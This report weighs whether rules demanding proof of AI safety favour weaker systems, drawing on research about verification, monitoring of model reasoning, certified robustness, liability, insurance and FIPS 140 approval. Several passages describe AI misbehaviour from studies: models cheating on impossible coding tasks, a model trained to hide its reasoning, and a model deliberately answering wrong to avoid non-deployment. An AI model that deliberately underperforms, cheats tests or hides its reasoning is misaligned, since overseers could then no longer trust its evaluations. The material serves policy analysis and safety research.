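A stronger model's mistakes may be subtler, even if it writes just as clearly. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems with known answers and then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. When stronger models solved the problems, the checkers caught a substantially smaller share of the errors and were only slightly better at recognising correct answers.

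Stronger models also make fewer errors, so the number of errors that get past the checker could rise or fall. Suppose a weak model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and the checker catches 80 percent of them, so 4 errors get through. A stronger model gets 10 wrong, but if the checker catches half of those, 5 get through and the weaker model is safer. If the checker catches 70 percent, 3 get through and the stronger model is safer.

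Checking answers can narrow the capability gap between two systems. When Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter the answers of two Google models, Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B, the difference between the models' scores fell by 76 percent. A buyer with a good checker may therefore lose less by choosing the weaker system than the unfiltered scores suggest.

The checker doesn't have to be as capable as the system it checks. For example, *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that when three models checked their own solutions to hard maths problems, they judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right when solving the problems. Some answers are easy to check however hard they were to find. Anyone can confirm the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them together, no matter how powerful the system that found them. Other outputs are only partly easy to check.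 A pharmacist can look up a dangerous drug combination that a prescription-checking system reports, but can't easily confirm that the system hasn't missed one.

### Monitoring for misbehaviour

A regulator may also want to know whether a system cheated, deceived its user or acted on a bias. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict such properties of a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another AI model that reads the first one's reasoning.

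*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues behind OpenAI's announcement, describes 13 evaluations. Some change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can tell that the hint affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify the one the model used. A third group includes coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. If the model's program passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to notice.

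The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent and clears 80 percent scores 0.72, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Multiplying the two stops a monitor from getting a good score by flagging everything.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI then examined the effect of size by training a family of models with a hundredfold range in the computing power used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It gave all the models the same further training on maths, science and coding, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared them at equal capability.

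In general, a small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor. This is probably because a larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so more of the work can happen inside the network, where a monitor can't read it. A smaller model has to write down more of its steps.

OpenAI calls the downside of this swap a monitorability tax, and its size depends on the alternative. The small model performs about as well as the large one at low effort but uses more computing power. If the buyer would otherwise have used that computing power to let the large model reason for longer, the swap also slightly reduces capability. Each answer may also take longer, which OpenAI did not include in the tax.

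If C were a large model running at low effort, its developer might be able to offer a smaller, slower version that was as accurate and easier to check. The results are less encouraging for a system that already runs a large model at full effort, because a smaller model may not be able to match its accuracy. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and one was well off the trend. The company measured capability only on maths, science and coding problems similar to those in the training.

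### Whether monitorability falls as models improve

Guan and colleagues followed two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Monitorability rose early in both and then stayed roughly level, apart from a noticeable dip midway through one. It fell sharply in a separate experiment that rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning. That model wrote much less, and some of its reasoning eventually shrank to filler words such as "Weasel".

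In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) found a case in which larger models depend more on their written reasoning. Each model tracked four lettered boxes through a series of swaps and wrote down their positions after every swap. Xin replaced one set of written positions with an incorrect one and let the model continue. If the final answer followed from the incorrect positions, the model was relying on what it had written.

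The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the altered state 16 to 18 percent of the time, while the largest, with 14 billion, did so 97 to 100 percent of the time. Part of the rise occurred because the small models could not track the boxes at all, but among the more capable models the trend held even on problems where the model's own notes had been correct.

The same experiment shows how the pattern could reverse. No model could manage four or more swaps without writing down the steps. But with only two swaps, success without notes rose from 9 percent for the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58 percent for the largest. A model needs notes only for problems too long to solve internally, and that limit rises as models improve. Xin tested only one artificial task and no model larger than 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show where the limit lies for the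 strongest models.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, February 2026) separates monitorability from capability more directly by measuring both while training two small models on different mixtures of maths, code, science and instruction-following tasks. Capability rose in most cases, but its correlation with monitorability was weak and changed sign between models and subjects. The choice of training data mattered more. Adding a final stage of instruction-following tasks raised the best monitorability score from 0.54 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the other.

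Some of Xiong and colleagues' results do show a trade-off. Letting one model write longer responses during training improved its performance slightly but lowered its average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding about longer reasoning, because OpenAI varied how long a finished model reasoned, while Xiong and colleagues varied the limit on response length during training. Their models had only 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, so the lack of a consistent relationship may not carry over to much larger systems. They also warn that a model can score well on monitorability through close attention to the question, even if its answer doesn't really depend on its written reasoning.

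Developers can also train explicitly for monitorability, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) does. Monitorability remains tricky to measure, however. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that an apparent fall in monitorability during one of OpenAI's training runs was a statistical artefact. The model had almost stopped misbehaving in that test, so there was little for the monitor to detect. OpenAI plans to publish monitorability results for its future frontier reasoning models, for as long as such monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. A regulator could credit those results, although they would come from the developer.

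### Proving properties of neural networks

Formal verification replaces a monitor's judgement with a mathematical proof. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the usual goal for image classifiers. Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph x as a dog. The verifier tries to prove that

for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε, the network's label is still "dog".

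With ε set at 2/255, for example, each pixel can get lighter or darker by up to two steps on the usual brightness scale. A successful proof covers every such alteration, including those no attacker has thought of. It doesn't cover larger alterations or show whether the network will recognise a different dog.

Exact proofs become slow to compute because many networks are built from units that are either on or off. If the permitted alterations could switch 20 of these units, the verifier may have to consider about a million combinations, and with 40 units, about a trillion. Good verifiers rule out most combinations early, but *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes that exact methods still take exponential time in the worst case.

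A method that needs less computation finds a range of possible values for each unit and passes these ranges from layer to layer. The ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide. Suppose two units both copy an input that lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method treats the two copies as if they could vary separately, so it gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width builds up over many layers until the proof fails, even if the network is robust.

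Developers can get around this with certified training, which rewards a network for keeping the ranges narrow. These networks are much easier to verify, but Kaulen and colleagues report that they generally perform far worse on unaltered images than conventionally trained ones. Developers can choose how much accuracy to trade for provable robustness. Some of the reported loss is avoidable, because an automated search found settings that beat many published results on both measures. But when Kaulen and colleagues tuned the competing methods equally well, recent progress looked smaller than the methods' inventors had claimed, especially for larger alterations.

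More computing power and better methods can recover part of the loss. Melis and colleagues train a network to imitate a "teacher" network that resists attacks well in practice but is hard to verify. Their method raised the share of images with a proof by up to 5.4 percentage points over a related technique. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also reports gains from using such a teacher, but its approach requires extra computation during training or verification.

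All this work is still small in scale. The networks in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) include ones with 166,406, 416,506 and about 1.05 million parameters. GPT-OSS-120B has over 100,000 times as many as the largest of these. Even if the methods worked on a model that size, someone would still have to define "misses no dangerous drug combination" as a mathematical property of a language model.

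Developers can get a weaker guarantee without losing accuracy. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) derives upper limits on the average error rates of networks trained in the ordinary way. The limit for one network was 12.4 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, and 44.6 percent on a harder set with a hundred categories. For a vision transformer, which shares its basic design with today's language models, the limit on the harder set was too loose to be informative. Such a guarantee covers typical cases, so it doesn't rule out a rare disaster or an attack. But the health regulator in the running example asks for a rate of harm, so a guarantee about a rate is closer to what it needs than proof about every possible input.

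### Showing that a system cannot do the harm

A safety case can sometimes avoid predicting how a system will behave by showing that the system can't do the harm in question, which is called an inability argument. For biological weapons, a developer lists the tasks an attacker would need help with, then tests the model on them with good prompts, suitable tools and perhaps extra training, so that it performs as well as it can. If the model still fails by a clear margin, the developer doesn't need to prove that it would refuse to help or that its filters work, because an attacker would gain little by getting past them.

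This kind of evidence is easiest to produce for a weak system. A model that can't explain basic laboratory methods passes immediately. But if a model can help scientists develop vaccines, it may also have many of the skills that an attacker wants, so its developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold. That is much harder to prove, because attackers will look for an approach that nobody tested. If filters stop 99.9 percent of 100,000 malicious requests, 100 still get through. The stronger model might prevent far more harm through its medical uses, but its safety file would be longer and less conclusive.

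Anthropic was partway through this change in 2026. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known types of weapon and a higher one for help with novel weapons. According to its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from September, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. Anthropic could therefore no longer base its safety case for Claude Opus 5.5 on an inability to help with known weapons, but it could still make that argument about Claude Mythos 5.2 and novel weapons.

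The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Showing that a model lacks an ability takes more testing the closer the model is to the threshold. A model that fails a task 100 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That possibility matters a great deal if the model can already do most related tasks, but hardly matters if it is very bad at all of them.

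More capable models may also be better at failing on purpose. In one example from Guan and colleagues, a model learned that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. It wrote in its reasoning, "So choose C to be wrong." A tester who saw only the answer would have taken it as evidence that the model lacked the knowledge. Inability arguments about strong models may therefore come to depend on monitorable reasoning as well as test results, while those about weak models hardly need it.

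### Which parts of the conflict are likely to last

Where useful and harmful skills overlap, developers of more capable models will lose the inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the skills to cause harm, unless they can remove the dangerous skill and leave the useful ones intact. Better tests can locate the threshold more accurately, but they can't make a capable model incapable. This loss matters most for general-purpose models that people might misuse. It matters much less for a prescription checker, whose main danger is making mistakes, because its developer could never claim that it is unable to make any.

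Exact proof also has a lasting limit. Kaulen and colleagues point out that proving even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete, which means that computer scientists know of no method that is fast in every case and mostly doubt that one exists. This limit applies to the worst case, so developers can still build particular networks that are easy to verify. Clear writing also can't make up for what a checker doesn't know, as the science questions showed. A regulator can address that problem by hiring experts or using a better checking model, but it will have to keep doing so as the systems improve.

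Much of the rest is a matter of computing power. Running a smaller model for longer takes more of it, and so does certified training with a teacher. OpenAI also found that monitors did better when they could ask a model follow-up questions about what it had just done and read its reasoning about the reply. An auditor could limit the extra computation by doing this only for suspicious cases.

Other parts of the conflict come from how developers currently build and sell models. Most reasoning models learn mainly from rewards for correct answers, which do not encourage them to write for a weaker reader. The decoupled prover-verifier method suggests that training them to do so need not reduce accuracy. Researchers also dispute whether interpretable models for tabular data, such as credit records, have to be less accurate. Some evidence is missing only because vendors withhold it, and they could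 release it at any time without changing their models. Roytburg and colleagues, for example, had to leave out the leading proprietary models because their developers show customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the full traces.

How strongly a rule favours weak systems therefore depends on what it requires. If it requires proof that a system lacks some ability, or a guarantee about every possible input, some capable systems will fail however much their developers spend. If monitored reasoning or a well-measured error rate is enough, C's developer may be able to comply without making C worse, but will have to decide whether approval is worth the expense.

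## How buyers and vendors respond to the rule

The more buyers want proof, the more reason C's developer has to pay for it. Suppose the health regulator lets each hospital choose between V and C. The managers of one hospital may buy V even though they believe C's developer and so expect 10 serious harms per 100,000 prescriptions with V and 6 with C.

### The hospital's choice

The hospital's payoff from a system is roughly

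B − h × L × S.

Here B is the system's value to the hospital minus what the hospital pays for it, h is the number of serious harms, L is the chance that the hospital has to pay for each one, and S is what it then pays in damages and legal costs. The expected sanction is h × L × S.

L depends on what the hospital can prove after an accident. Suppose S is £1 million. With V, the hospital can show a court the evidence behind its purchase and has to pay in one case in five. With C, it can show little more than the developer's assurances and has to pay in seven cases in ten.

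| | V | C |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harms (h) | 10 | 6 |
| Chance of paying for each (L) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Expected sanction | £2 million | £4.2 million |

If B is the same for both systems, the hospital buys V, even though its managers expect V to injure four more patients than C would. They would choose C only if its L were below one in three.

Choosing C over V would prevent four harms and save the hospital £800,000, because each harm from V costs it £200,000 on average. But the hospital would have a weaker defence in the other six cases, which would add £3 million to its costs. If it had to pay for every harm regardless of what it could prove, V would cost it £10 million and C £6 million, so it would buy C.

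### What courts are likely to punish

The best-known argument that the law creates this kind of bias comes from medicine, in Price, Gerke and Cohen's *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, they argued that a doctor may be liable if she follows an AI recommendation that departs from standard care and the patient is injured, whereas the law protects doctors who give standard care. Doctors therefore have a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which gives up most of the benefit of a system that is sometimes right when standard practice is wrong. They also expected that AI might eventually become part of the standard of care.

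*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the argument on 2,000 American adults. Each participant read about an ovarian cancer patient whose doctor consulted an AI system about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

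*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

| AI advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
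|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The later article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident slip on a seven-point scale.)

None of the four groups clearly favored doctors who rejected nonstandard advice over those who accepted it, although Price and his co-authors' view of how people judge these cases implies that they would. The Americans surveyed in 2020 slightly preferred doctors who accepted it, and Tacconelli and colleagues found the two choices statistically equivalent in all three of their samples. Their test was fairly loose, ruling out only differences of half a standard deviation or more.

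American hospitals still have some reason to prefer a conventional tool. Participants in both American samples gave their highest rating to doctors who accepted standard advice, so a system that rarely departs from the guidelines is safest for the doctors who use it. The German doctors, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint, showed no such preference.

Neither experiment tested a system like C. Tobia and colleagues told participants that the AI had all the relevant regulatory approvals, and the later study described it as the hospital's routine tool. Jurors might be much harder on a doctor who followed a system that nobody outside its developer had approved. Participants also heard no expert witnesses and judged only cases in which harm had already occurred. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's overall risk also depends on how likely the treatment is to cause harm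 (h in the hospital's calculation).

The experiments also leave out doctors who use no AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that using medical AI is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. Suppose the hospital keeps checking prescriptions by hand, with 15 serious harms per 100,000, and has to pay in only one case in ten because it followed normal practice. Its expected sanction is then £1.5 million, less than with either V or C, even though checking by hand is the most dangerous option for patients.

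Courts have had few chances to settle these questions. The same review cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

### Insurance

A hospital can insure itself against S, but then the insurer also has to judge the system. Suppose insurers pay £1 million for every serious harm and charge exactly what they expect to pay. Cover for V costs £10 million per 100,000 prescriptions. Insurers can't distinguish C from D, whose developer also claims 6 harms but whose true rate is 30. If half the unproven systems are like C and half are like D, cover for either costs £18 million. The hospital would pay £8 million more to insure C than V, even though C is safer.

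Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, analyses a similar cross-subsidy among professional firms that use AI, only some of which keep their staff skilled enough to catch its mistakes. An insurer that prices the whole profession together makes the careful firms pay for the careless ones. In Bauer's model, more insurance capital doesn't widen the range of contracts over which clients can tell careful firms from careless ones, unless the insurer also audits the firms. Some insurers have started to sell dedicated AI liability cover with limits in the tens of millions, but the size of these policies is little indication of how closely anyone has examined the systems.

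Other insurers have withdrawn cover. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) lists generative AI exclusions that took effect from January 2026. They include three endorsements (CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08) to the standard liability forms published by the insurance data company Verisk, and a broader exclusion by the insurer W.R. Berkley.

An exclusion of this kind depends on the technology a system uses, not on its safety record. If V and C both use generative AI, the hospital loses cover with either one, so the exclusion gives it no direct reason to prefer V. If V is conventional software, the hospital keeps its cover only by choosing V, and better evidence about C would not change that.

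Exclusions also make it harder for C's developer to offer a guarantee in place of proof. Suppose a failure costs the hospital £1 million, and the hospital can prove 85 percent of failures. The developer has to promise about £1.18 million per proven failure for the hospital to recover its losses on average. Bauer argues that the provable share may fall as AI improves, because the remaining errors are increasingly ones that other models share. A reviewer who relies on a similar model may miss them. If the hospital could prove only 51 percent of failures, the promise would have to be £1.96 million.

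The promise is worthless if the developer can't pay or a court won't enforce it. Bauer estimates that US courts enforce little more than the actual loss, while English courts may enforce 1.2 to 4 times as much. He applies the model to six types of contract in four jurisdictions. The provider's capital is the tighter limit in 3 of the 24 cases without insurance exclusions and in 11 with them. These figures rest on assumed values, and Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, so they are better read as an illustration than a measurement of the market.

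### Checklists, and what buyers have actually done

A hospital's purchasing department can exclude C before anyone compares expected sanctions. Under the earlier assumptions about the courts, C could make up for its weak paperwork by causing fewer than about 2.9 harms per 100,000. But if the purchasing checklist requires an outside certificate, C fails even if it causes no harms. A checklist is easy to apply and protects the hospital from systems like D, but it doesn't let an exceptionally good record compensate for a missing document.

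There is little direct evidence that buyers have chosen weaker AI systems for these reasons. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (2025), a systematic review of research on doctors' attitudes to AI, found a "dearth of empirical data" on legal issues. Only 3 percent of the studies mentioned malpractice, and their findings differed. German doctors expected AI to reduce their legal risk, for instance by improving their records, while gastrointestinal specialists in the Netherlands saw legal uncertainty as a major disadvantage.

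In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of British general practitioners, one doctor wrote that AI would be more welcome if someone removed the litigation risk. Another feared that patients would sue doctors for not ordering tests that ChatGPT had suggested. These comments show that liability affects how doctors feel about using AI, but they don't show whether it affects which system doctors choose. Stronger evidence would come from purchasing records that identified the systems rejected for lack of documents, and from data on how those systems performed elsewhere.

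### How a vendor meets the requirement

Vendors know that buyers reward documents, so they can supply the documents and little else. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this response as proxy compliance, in which a vendor meets the visible requirement but does less to reduce harm than would be worthwhile for society.

The model has a vendor and a deployer, such as a hospital, and works as follows:

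1. The vendor chooses its system's auditability, t, and how much work to put into mitigation, e, which means reducing harm. Both cost money.
2. The deployer sees both choices. It adopts the system if t reaches a fixed minimum, the procurement floor, and then decides how much monitoring, m, to do.
3. Harm occurs with probability θ − e, where θ is the risk without mitigation.
4. If there is harm, evidence of it emerges with probability p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm), where α and β measure how much auditability and monitoring help. The vendor pays a penalty only if there is evidence.

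The deployer monitors because evidence may help it recover some of its losses, for example by threatening to change supplier. That threat is weaker if switching is expensive. Burnat and Davidson divide the share of losses that evidence can recover by 1 + s, where s is the cost of switching, so a locked-in deployer gains less from monitoring and does less of it.

The vendor sets auditability, t, exactly at the floor. Any more would cost money and make penalties more likely, without winning any more business. The vendor stops there because evidence can be used against it, whereas in the multitask model documented work displaces other work.

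It then chooses how much harm to prevent. With its costs and the penalty scaled to 1, the answer is

e = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)/(1 + βm) + Δ,

up to a maximum of θ, at which point there is no harm left to prevent. Δ is the extra exposure to penalties that comes from independent audits. More monitoring or stronger audits therefore lead to more mitigation.

In the worked example, θ is 0.6, the floor is 0.2, and the other parameters are 1. Preventing all the harm would be worth the cost to society.

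| Setting | s | Δ | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The vendor's documents are the same in all three settings. In the third, the deployer stops monitoring because it has nothing left to find.

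Almost all of the reduction in harm from the combined reform comes from independent audit. Burnat and Davidson calculate that a Δ of about 0.42 would eliminate harm in this example at any level of lock-in. Easier switching can't do the same, since the equations give expected harm of 0.21 even with s at zero. However, a Δ of 1 is a generous assumption. Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can become a ceremony in which the auditor and the vendor both benefit from looking rigorous. Such an audit adds little to Δ.

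Raising the floor from 0.2 to 0.5 would also reduce expected harm, from 0.37 to about 0.19, when lock-in is high and there is no independent audit. This result depends on the model's assumption that auditability helps people find evidence. If the required documents don't help an investigator, α is close to zero, and a higher floor adds paperwork with little effect on harm.

This distinction matters under the EU AI Act. Some providers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance, which mainly affects t. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models itself, which could raise Δ if it uses the power. Penalties tied directly to harm would avoid the problem of vendors controlling the evidence, but current law provides them only in part. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and doesn't require claimants to prove fault, but they must still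 prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two.

Burnat and Davidson describe their example as illustrative and have not fitted it to data. Their model predicts too little mitigation, but it has only one vendor, so it can't predict that a deployer will choose a weaker system. With a second vendor, the adoption rule would produce that choice too. The deployer can see e but adopts on t alone, so it would reject a vendor that had prevented almost all harm if that vendor's t were just below the floor.

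### Why nobody pays for enough checking

Buyers who want proof could pay for it themselves, but Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that buyers will often pay for too little, because a company that deploys AI keeps the gains and shares the harm with everyone else.

Suppose checking a system's outputs would cost £3 million and prevent £10 million of harm. A hospital that bears 20 percent of the harm would save only £2 million, so it wouldn't check them. It would do so only if it bore more than 30 percent of the harm. The hospital also has little reason to count the value of its findings to other hospitals, which could use them for free.

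Catalini and colleagues expect the problem to grow. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making tasks cheaper to automate, while verifying the results depends on scarce human time. Automation may also leave fewer people who can check the results in the future, since junior staff learn by doing the routine work that AI takes over. Using AI to check AI can create false confidence if both systems miss the same errors.

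This is probably too pessimistic for work whose results are easy to check. The shortage is more likely to persist for work such as prescription screening, where a pharmacist has to redo much of the job to be sure the system missed nothing.

A shortage of verification can lead to too much use of unverified systems, as Catalini and colleagues predict, or to a bias towards verifiable ones. Without a rule, hospitals deploy C and D unchecked. A rule that requires proof keeps D out, but it also keeps C out if nobody had enough to gain from paying for its trial.

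### When a weak rule lowers safety

A safety requirement can also backfire when several companies build a system in turn. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as checking prescriptions. Each can make the system safer, and they share the revenue.

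A simple version shows how the effect arises. Suppose each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 2, the companies split the revenue equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, for a total of 1. The table shows the results when a regulator sets minimum levels.

| Minimum for developer's system | Minimum for final product | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
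|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A legal minimum of 0.8 makes the final product less safe, even though the unregulated product already exceeds it. The minimum lets the developer do nothing and rely on the specialist to reach it. The specialist goes ahead because it still makes a small profit.

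Minimum levels for both companies prevent this. In the last row, they also leave both better off, because each can count on the other's contribution. The model supports stronger rules in the right places, so it is a poor argument against regulation in general.

Laufer and colleagues assume that the regulator can measure safety perfectly, so the effect doesn't depend on safety being hard to prove. In practice, the two problems could make each other worse. A health regulator may be able to inspect the specialist's product but not the developer's work, and would then regulate only the specialist.

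### When training changes the evidence

Training can also make the evidence less informative. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 40 of every 100 tasks and mentions them in its written reasoning for 30 of those tasks. If its developer penalises it for mentioning shortcuts, the model may learn to mention them in only 10 tasks while still taking them in all 40. In an OpenAI experiment, rewarding a model for hiding its reasoning made it much harder to monitor.

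An auditor who counted only the admitted shortcuts would record a fall from 30 to 10. If a regulator gives credit for reasoning with few such admissions, developers have a reason to train their models to produce it. The regulator would then need to know how a developer trained the model to tell whether few admissions meant good behaviour or less disclosure.

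## Rules that approve one fixed version: cryptographic software and medical AI

Developers keep changing software after they sell it, but a test result applies only to the version tested. If a regulator approves only that version, every improved version is unapproved. Buyers may then have to choose between the approved version and a better one.

Suppose the developer of V, the approved prescription checker, finds a fault that causes 3 of its 10 serious harms per 100,000 uses. The repair takes a week, but the regulator needs a year to test and approve the repaired version. If hospitals use V to check 100,000 prescriptions a month, the fault will cause 36 more serious harms during that year.

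The regulator still has a reason to make hospitals wait, because repairs sometimes go wrong. Suppose one repair in ten introduces a fault that causes 20 extra harms per 100,000, and the regulator's tests would catch it. Using repairs before the tests are complete prevents 3 harms and causes 2 on average, so patients are better off without the wait. If one repair in five introduces such a fault, early use causes 4 harms on average, and waiting is safer.

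The US government has faced this trade-off in cryptographic software for many years, and one part of it has recently changed its answer.

### Approval by version number

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, creates digital signatures and generates keys. Federal Information Processing Standard 140 (FIPS 140) sets security requirements for these modules. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the programme that validates them. A vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test its module, and the programme reviews the laboratory's report and issues a certificate.

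US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need cryptography. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) states that with unvalidated cryptography, "in effect the data would be considered unprotected plaintext". Each entry on NIST's public list names the version that passed, and a user who modifies a module voids its validation. If an agency fixed a flaw in its own copy, its data would therefore officially count as unencrypted.

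An early case involved OpenSSL, an open-source library that many products use to encrypt internet traffic. In 2007 its developers learned of a security flaw in the random number generator of their validated module. *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module* (Metzger, 2007) relays an explanation from Steve Marquess of the Open Source Software Institute that the developers could work around the flaw without changing the code subject to the strictest approval rules. But the programme also wanted them to fix a harmless bug in a self-test inside that code, and that fix would take longer to approve.

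Meanwhile the programme declared the random number generator non-compliant. Almost all cryptography needs random numbers, so this effectively revoked the validation of the whole module. Until the programme approved the new version, users had neither a valid certificate nor an approved fix. Marquess thought the wait might be as short as a couple of weeks.

Other organisations copied the federal requirement and inherited the problem. Aas (2016) described it in *HSM FIPS validation and critical vulnerabilities*, writing from Let's Encrypt, one of the certificate authorities that vouch for the identity of websites. The industry's rules seemed to require these authorities to run only validated firmware on the devices that hold their keys, and also to patch critical flaws. An authority could not do both if the only fix came in unvalidated firmware. The only option Aas could see was to document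 why the flaw didn't need fixing, which he thought undesirable.

### A faster route for repairs

In 2018 NIST added a quicker way to revalidate a module after a published security flaw. Fabien Deboyser, an engineer at the security company Thales, chaired the working group behind it. Deboyser (2018) explained in *Reconciling Vulnerability Responses Within FIPS 140 Security Certifications* that FIPS 140 had previously lacked a dedicated process for such repairs, although other certification schemes had one.

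Under the current version of this route, a laboratory confirms that the vendor changed only what the flaw required. It then retests the requirements that the change affects and runs a limited set of other tests. The vendor doesn't have to meet most of the guidance issued since the original validation, so a small repair doesn't require a full reassessment.

Once the repaired version passes, however, the old version normally loses its validation. NIST makes an exception if the vendor can show how users can contain the flaw without the repair. Revoking the old validation stops vendors from selling a version with a known flaw as validated, but a customer that can't upgrade immediately may fall out of compliance because its supplier fixed the flaw.

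Full validation takes much longer than the testing it requires. According to Lawlor (2025), a typical validation at the lowest security level takes about a year, including two to four months of testing. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that one Amazon module spent at least 377 days in the queue between May 2025 and June 2026, the first 301 of them with the status "Review Pending". Earlier waits were longer. For the months up to May 2024, Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* gives monthly figures of 620 to 728 days for validations under the newest version of the standard.

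None of these figures measures how quickly vendors get small security repairs through the faster route. NIST's public queue lists only full submissions and substantial updates.

### The flaws in OpenSSL's validated modules

OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* can be used to check how often the conflict arises. By August 2026 it listed 87 security flaws disclosed since the release of OpenSSL 3.0.0 and marked whether each one affected the validated part of the software. Of these, 77 did not, 9 did, and one, which was difficult to trigger inside the module, was marked "maybe".

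The validated module is only one part of the library, so the developers can repair most flaws without touching it. In two cases, however, OpenSSL answers "no" because the validation did not cover the affected type of processor, so people using those processors could still have had a problem.

The table shows the nine flaws marked "yes". Version 3.1.2 is the validated module with the latest certificate.

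| Flaw | Problem | First 3.0 release with the fix | Still in validated version 3.1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-4304 | Timing of RSA operations can leak information | 3.0.8 | No |
| CVE-2023-0217 | Fault in checks on DSA public keys | 3.0.8 | No |
| CVE-2023-1255 | Possible crash on 64-bit Arm processors | 3.0.9 | No |
| CVE-2023-6237 | Checking a public key can take very long | 3.0.13 | Yes |
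| CVE-2024-4603 | Checking a public key can take very long | 3.0.14 | Yes |
| CVE-2024-13176 | Timing of ECDSA signatures can leak information | 3.0.16 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-28386 | Module can read memory it should not | None needed (fixed in 3.6.2) | No, affects only the 3.6 module |
| CVE-2026-31790 | Failed RSA operation may leak memory contents | 3.0.20 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-42770 | Module can skip a check on another party's key | 3.0.21 | Yes |

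The certificate for version 3.1.2 runs until 10 March 2030. Certificates generally last five years, so this one probably dates from March 2025. OpenSSL had released fixes for the two slow key checks in 2024, so the module already lacked known fixes when it was certified.

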